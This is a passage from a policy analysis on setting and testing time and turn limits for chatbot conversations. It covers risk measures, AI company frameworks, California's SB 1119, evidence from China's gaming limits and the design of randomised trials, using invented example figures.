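For severe harms, the upper bound is usually the better basis for a decision because it doesn't treat a lack of data as evidence of safety. But it puts small services at a disadvantage because they have less data. A newcomer that reviewed all of its first 1,000 sessions and found no harm has an upper bound of about 3,000 per million, about 16 times the bound for the large service. A regulator could give newcomers a temporary limit while they collect data, instead of treating them as if they were known to be dangerous.

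### Acceptable risk in AI frameworks

By contrast, the frameworks that AI companies use for their most serious risks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with parts of the AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They may express the result as a word such as "moderate", a matrix, or a range of probabilities and damages in euros. They must also define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities and apply a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in their tests and safeguards.

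The code doesn't set an acceptable probability of harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but must fix it in advance, so that they can't adjust it just before a release. The code gives usage restrictions as one example of how to limit a model's availability when a risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't specify how strict they should be.

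OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets a higher bar for severe harm, at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable using capability tiers, safety margins and an overall judgement of the evidence.

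The threshold applies to deaths in a "single incident," so it wouldn't be met if a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, even though the total is above 50. OpenAI handles such harms through other safeguards, but a company can't use a threshold meant for mass-casualty events to decide how long people may talk to a chatbot.

Anthropic has moved away from a fixed commitment on risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example,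 small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic also promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

The criteria for acceptable risk in these frameworks do not base usage limits on expected shortfall or a percentile of use. This is sensible for catastrophic misuse, where one successful request could be enough to cause the harm, so what the model can do may matter more than how long people use it. But a capability threshold provides little guidance for harms that build up over a long conversation.

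The frameworks do resemble an upper confidence bound in one respect. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Under its governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A company could apply the same rule to usage by keeping a strict limit until it has enough data to show that a looser one is safe.

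### Matching the measure to the harm

For common, mild harms such as repetitive or off-tone replies, the rate per million sessions is the best starting point. There is plenty of data on these harms, so the upper bound on the rate will be close to the estimate. Multiplying the rate by the share of harm that occurs after a proposed cap gives the most harm the cap could prevent per million sessions. The company can weigh that figure against the number of sessions the cap would interrupt.

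For rare harms that are severe for one person, such as a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode, the number of people harmed should drive the limit. The rate is still useful for comparing models. In the invented month, 71 of the 166 harms came after turn 64, so a cap at that turn could prevent at most about 16 a week. A weekly count of 38 can easily vary by 12 in either direction by chance, so the company should combine several weeks and use the upper bound. If the harm builds up across conversations, the relevant share is the share of harms that occur after a given amount of use per person, not per session.

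For catastrophes that would harm many people, the best measure is the probability per year of exceeding a stated level of harm, again with an upper bound. Suppose a company wants to keep this below 1% and each session has a one-in-100-million chance of causing a catastrophe. It could allow only about a million sessions a year, which would mean cutting 92% of the traffic in the running example. The company therefore needs a safer model, or tighter controls on what the model can do, more than it needs a message limit. Expected shortfall is a good addition when losses vary widely in size and have a finite mean. If the mean may be infinite, a hard ceiling on what an agent can spend or delete is safer than relying on any statistic.

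The median is still the right figure for judging the burden on ordinary users, especially when a rule affects every session, because none of these measures shows that burden. Suppose a turn takes a minute and a service adds a 20-second age check at the start of each session. The check makes the median session, of 3.2 turns, about 10% longer, whereas using the mean of 5.8 turns would give only 6%.

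## Setting the limit and testing whether it reduces harm

Suppose the company in the running example is considering a cap of 50 turns per session. The cap would cut short about 0.8% of sessions. Those sessions average 127 turns, so they would lose about 77 turns each on average, which adds up to about 11% of all turns on the service.

The table shows how much harm the cap could prevent in a month with a million sessions, 166 of them harmful, if people stop talking when they reach it. The third row uses the invented month from the section on counting, in which the risk per turn rose in steps.

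| Risk curve | Share of harm prevented | Harmful sessions prevented | Sessions interrupted for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0% | 0 | no benefit |
| Constant per turn | 11% | 17 | about 460 |
| Rising in steps | 46% | 76 | about 105 |
| Rising with each turn | 82% | 135 | about 60 |

The cap interrupts the same 8,000 sessions in every row. If risk rises with each turn, most of the benefit comes from a few very long sessions. The cap removes 31% of the risk of a 60-turn session and 99% of the risk of a 500-turn one.

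### When people carry on talking

These figures are too optimistic if people open a new chat after reaching the cap. Suppose everyone does, and talks for as long as they had planned. If risk rises with each turn but starts again from zero in the new chat, the cap prevents 74% of the harm instead of 82%. If risk per turn is constant, the cap prevents none. If every session carries the same risk regardless of length, harm rises by nearly 2% because there are more sessions.

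The cap's benefit depends far more on how the heaviest users respond than on the average response. Suppose everyone stops at the cap except the people whose sessions would have passed 300 turns, who paste the old conversation into a new chat and continue at the same rising risk. They make up only about 6% of the people the cap interrupts, but their workaround cuts the share of harm prevented from 82% to 19%. The company could accurately report that about 94% of interrupted users complied, even though the cap had lost most of its benefit.

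One remedy is to keep counting turns when someone opens a new chat soon after the last one, so that only a real break resets the count. This would also affect people who return for a harmless reason, such as a question about dinner, so the company might allow a few extra turns.

### Alternatives to a hard stop

A break reminder lets people continue. If one in ten people leaves when a reminder appears at turn 50, the reminder prevents about 8% of the harm if risk rises during a session and 1% if risk is constant. It would prevent less if the people who leave were about to finish anyway. Reminders burden users very little, so a small benefit could justify them, but a company shouldn't assume they work as well as a cap.

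A company can also clear or shorten the context without ending the conversation. If a long context is the only reason risk rises, doing this every 50 turns would prevent the same 74% of harm as making everyone start a new conversation. But this could remove an earlier mention of suicide from the context, so the model would need a record of warning signs.

A company can also check longer sessions more closely. After turn 50, a second model could read the conversation every ten turns and look for signs of trouble, which would take about 61,000 checks per million sessions. If 1% of checks raised a false alarm, the company would intervene wrongly about 610 times, compared with the 8,000 sessions a hard cap would interrupt. If the checks caught 60% of the later harms in time, they would prevent nearly half of all harm under the rising curve. These rates are invented, and a company would need to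 measure them in long conversations, where classifiers may do worse.

Interventions based on detected risk can start at any turn, so they are the only option here that helps much when risk is flat across turns. The company might show a helpline number, switch to a safer model or alert a person. Showing a helpline number unnecessarily is a minor annoyance, but messaging a teenager's parents unnecessarily could do real damage, so the company can show the number at a lower level of detected risk than it requires for messaging parents.

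For agents, a budget of actions or money is usually better than a time limit, since a fast agent can do a lot in a minute. The budget should also set different limits for different kinds of action. An agent might be free to read 1,000 files and edit 50, but need approval to delete anything. A single limit of 200 actions would interrupt harmless reading and still allow 200 deletions. The agent also needs a safe way to stop, because halting it halfway through moving a database could cause the damage the budget was meant to prevent.

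### Heavy users who benefit and people in crisis

In the invented month, a 50-turn cap would interrupt 8,000 sessions, about 76 of which would have gone on to a first harm. More than 99% of the people it stopped would have come to no harm, and some would lose something valuable. A student might lose a tutor partway through a problem, and someone who is ill or grieving might lose company.

Whether preventing one harm justifies 105 interruptions depends on how severe the harm is and how annoying the interruptions are. A two-minute pause that saves the conversation is much less annoying than a stop that deletes it.

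The most serious danger is that a cap cuts off someone in crisis. If 1% of interrupted sessions involved a person in crisis, the cap would cut off 80 of these people a month, about as many as the harms it could prevent. Some might be better off because the chatbot was making things worse, but others might have no one else to talk to at that hour. Usage data can't show which effect is larger.

A sensible design would check for signs of crisis before the cap takes effect. If there are any, the service could switch to a model with a short context, offer a direct connection to a helpline, and keep responding while the person decides whether to accept. Some users would learn to mention suicide to get more time, but that's much less harmful than abandoning someone who means it.

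### Time limits in law and company policy

The first American rules on companion chatbots relied on reminders. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to notify users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice every three hours for users the company knows are minors, reminding them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

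By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Only some require repeated notices during long conversations.

California then adopted time limits in SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 companies must by default limit under-18s to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so they are fixed for any child whose account isn't linked to a parent's.

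The law may also affect many adults. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone, and that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

A June version of the bill applied the one-hour limit to a "single conversation", so a child could have avoided the limit by opening a new chat. The final law applies it to a "single continuous usage session", which is better, but doesn't define how long a break must be before a new session begins. The daily limit covers all of a company's companion chatbots but not those of its competitors, so a child who uses three services could talk for six hours a day.

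The law also repeals the three-hour break reminder. That repeal appears to take effect in January 2027, six months before the time limits, which would leave minors in California with neither in the meantime.

China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025 that human-like chatbots prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours a day in late 2025 as a step towards barring them from open-ended chats. Meta has added daily time limits to its parental controls.

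If a turn takes a minute, a one-hour limit allows 60 turns and a three-hour limit allows 180. In the running example, these limits would have very different effects.

| Limit | Sessions that reach it | Harm after it, constant risk per turn | Harm after it, rising risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.6% | 9% | 79% |
| Three hours | 0.12% | 4% | 62% |

A reminder every three hours would reach only about one session in 850. If risk rises as a session goes on, those sessions matter a great deal, but the reminder would prevent harm only if people acted on it.

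### The evidence for one hour and two hours

California's lawmakers don't seem to have published any evidence for setting the limits at one and two hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, describes lawsuits, research on flattery and reports of psychosis at length, but it doesn't explain those numbers. Neither does the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, in which the bill's authors argue for it.

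The cases in the committee's analysis don't clearly support a session limit. Several, including Adam Raine's, involve months of conversations. One involves a single four-hour conversation before a suicide, but the man was 23, so a limit for minors wouldn't have applied to him. The cases are also mostly allegations from lawsuits, and they don't show at what length of use the risk rises.

The committee also reports that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11% use them daily. Those figures measure how often teenagers use chatbots but not how long they talk, so they can't be used to estimate how many would reach either limit.

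TechNet, a technology industry group, objected in its submission to the committee that fixed limits replace the risk assessment the bill itself requires. It also pointed out that a rule for companion chatbots would cover a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. The second objection is fairly strong, because an hour of algebra and an hour of romantic role-play are unlikely to carry the same risk.

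Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, advises lawmakers not to regulate time limits. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, Ambrose prefers controls that let parents set limits, because families and children differ. California's law partly does this, since parents can adjust both settings. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen when parents do nothing, and a default matters most for the children of those parents.

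In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) lists the requirements that OpenAI strongly supports, including tools for parents to guide and limit their children's use, but doesn't mention the one-hour or two-hour figures. O'Leary adds that each week almost 90% of the teenagers on ChatGPT use it to learn, look things up, develop skills or get work done. This figure is a good reason not to ban teenagers from chatbots, but it describes typical use and provides little information about a teenager who talks to one for three hours at night.

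A one-hour limit is defensible as a precaution because safeguards can weaken in long conversations and waiting for perfect evidence would leave children at risk. But a limit set as a precaution should come with a plan to test it. The law requires independent audits, the first by 2029 for existing chatbots, and auditors must describe how companies tested whether their protective measures work. A company could meet that requirement with a proper trial or a much weaker test.

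### What happened when China limited gaming

The best-known test of a time limit comes from video games. In November 2019 China limited under-18s to 1.5 hours of online gaming a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined the 11 weeks before and after the change. The data covered 7 billion hours of play from about 2.4 billion player profiles in games built with the Unity software.

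Heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on six days a week, rose from 0.77% of profiles in an average week to 0.88%. Before looking at the data, the researchers decided to treat only a doubling or halving of the odds of heavy play as practically important, so they don't interpret the rise as a sign that China's rule backfired. Heavy play rose by more in several countries without such a rule, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden. When China tightened the rule in 2021 to one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays, heavy play again did not fall.

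Zendle and colleagues conclude that the most plausible explanation is an ineffective policy. The data are weaker evidence for that than their size suggests, because the researchers didn't know anyone's age. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, a rule that completely ended their heavy play would have lowered the overall figure only from 0.77% to 0.72%. Normal changes from week to week were larger than that. (The Tencent figure dates from after the rule began, so the share of minors may have been higher before.)

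The rule may also have shifted play between games or accounts. Unity's data come mainly from small studios, which may have been less able to check ages than a company like Tencent. If children left the large companies' games for those of small studios, heavy play could rise in the data while falling overall. Children may also have borrowed adults' accounts. The researchers looked for a surge in new accounts and found a slight fall, but that check would miss borrowing because it doesn't create a new account.

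Even a clear fall in playing time wouldn't have shown that children were better off. The researchers cite studies in which total playing time explained little of the variation in wellbeing. They also cite an analysis of self-reported data, which suggested that South Korea's night-time gaming ban hadn't reduced playing time.

So the gaming evidence is more a warning about enforcement than a test of whether time limits work. No published randomised trial of a chatbot time limit or break reminder seems to have measured harm. The committee's analysis gives one reason to doubt that reminding users a chatbot isn't human would help. It quotes research which found that users are often well aware of this when they reflect on it, but still find the relationship meaningful.

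### Running a trial with harm as the outcome

A cap on session length shortens sessions almost by definition, so a trial has to measure harm, not session length, to show whether the cap worked. The simplest design is to randomly assign some users to the cap and others to the current rules, then compare the number of harmful sessions in each group.

Suppose the harm rate is *p*₁ without the cap and *p*₂ with it. For rare harms, each group needs about

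7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent sessions. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If the cap halves the harm, the formula simplifies to about 47/*p*₁. The trial then needs about 47 harmful sessions in the uncapped group and 24 in the capped one, however rare the harm is.

| Harm rate without the cap | Reduction | Sessions needed in each group |
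|---|---|---|
| 500 per million (0.05%) | 50% | 94,000 |
| 166 per million | 82% (rising risk) | 84,000 |
| 166 per million | 46% (rising in steps) | 350,000 |
| 166 per million | 11% (constant risk per turn) | about 8 million |
| 1 per million | 50% | 47 million |

The service in the running example has a million sessions a month, so the first trial would take about six days of traffic and the last nearly eight years. For the rarest harms, a company will have to measure a more common warning sign instead, such as replies that encourage delusions. That is reasonable only if there is evidence that fewer such replies lead to less harm.

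The trial should randomise people instead of sessions. Otherwise, someone could reach the cap in one session and continue without it in the next. Randomising people requires a larger sample because one person's sessions are not independent. If everyone has ten sessions and the outcomes of one person's sessions have a correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises from 94,000 sessions to about 136,000.

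The company should follow people after they reach the cap, including into new chats, and ask a sample of them about their use of other services. It should count everyone in their assigned group, even if they get around the cap. Comparing only the people who complied would make the cap look better than it is, because those most determined to continue may also be at the highest risk.

Using a classifier to measure harm can easily bias the result. Longer chats produce more false alarms, so a cap that shortens chats could appear to reduce harm when it has only reduced false alarms.

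False alarms also make real effects harder to detect. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If the company counts raw flags, it needs about 415,000 sessions per group to detect a fall in the share of harmful sessions from 0.05% to 0.025%. With a perfect classifier, it would need 94,000. If people check the flags without knowing which group each session came from, it needs about 105,000. They would have to read only about 280 flagged sessions in total, so the check is worth doing.

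A cap at turn 50 affects few sessions, so most of the data from a trial of all users would be irrelevant. The company could instead randomize only the sessions that reach turn 50, stopping some and letting the others continue. In the invented month, about 0.95% of the sessions that reach turn 50 have their first harm after that point. If the cap halves that rate, the trial needs about 4,900 long sessions per group, or a little over a month of data. A trial of all users would need about 1.6 million sessions per group to detect the same effect, because harms before turn 50 would add noise.

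Randomising at turn 50 means that nobody knows about the cap until they reach it, so the trial would miss people who finish early to avoid the cap, spread their use over more sessions or leave the service. A good plan is to start with this smaller trial and, if the cap seems to help, introduce it for a random share of all users.

People outside the product team should watch the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial. They should pay particular attention to the hours after the cap cuts someone off. If more people in the capped group seek emergency help or report self-harm, the company shouldn't wait for the planned sample size before acting. Both groups should also keep every other safeguard, such as helpline referrals.

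California's law will create a natural experiment in July 2027. Researchers could compare 16- and 17-year-olds in California with those in states that have no time limit, and with young adults in both places. Companies will often know users' age brackets, which would solve the main problem with the gaming study. But the law also requires memory and notifications to be off by default and restricts flattery and romantic talk. If harm falls, it will be hard to tell how much the time limits contributed. Companies could separate the effects by randomising time limits in states that don't require them.

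### What to monitor and when to revise the limit

After introducing a cap, a company should keep tracking the harm measure it used to set the limit and the number of people the cap interrupts. It should also track how many of them start a new chat within an hour, how many show signs of crisis when the cap stops them, and how much harm occurs before the cap. If harm remains high but nearly all of it occurs in the first ten turns, lowering the cap from 50 turns to 40 won't help.

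The company should decide in advance what would make it reconsider the cap. In the invented month, the cap could reduce harmful sessions from 166 to about 90 if it worked perfectly. If 90 were the true average, chance alone would produce more than 112 in only about one month in a hundred. The company would therefore review the cap after a month with 130 harmful sessions, but not after one with 95. It should also review the cap after any suicide or other severe harm, without waiting for a statistical signal.

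Some changes should prompt a company to re-estimate the risk curve without waiting for harm to appear. The most obvious is a new model, which could make long conversations safer or riskier. A memory feature could carry problems across sessions, and a new group of users could change who has long conversations. California's law requires a new risk assessment before a company releases a substantially modified chatbot, which would be a good time to review the cap too.

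The company needs data from beyond turn 50 to find out whether it could safely loosen the cap. It could leave a random 5% of users uncapped, with the other safeguards in place. This group would have about 400 long sessions a month but only about four harms after turn 50, so it would take a year to observe about 46. If leaving the group uncapped for a year would be too dangerous, the company could raise the cap in small steps, as Microsoft did with Bing, and check for harm after each one.

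A limit should also have an expiry date. By that date, the company would have to show that the limit still reduces harm enough to justify the interruptions, or replace it with something that does. Without an expiry date, the company may keep a limit that doesn't reduce harm, because it inconveniences few people and no one can see the harms it is supposed to prevent.
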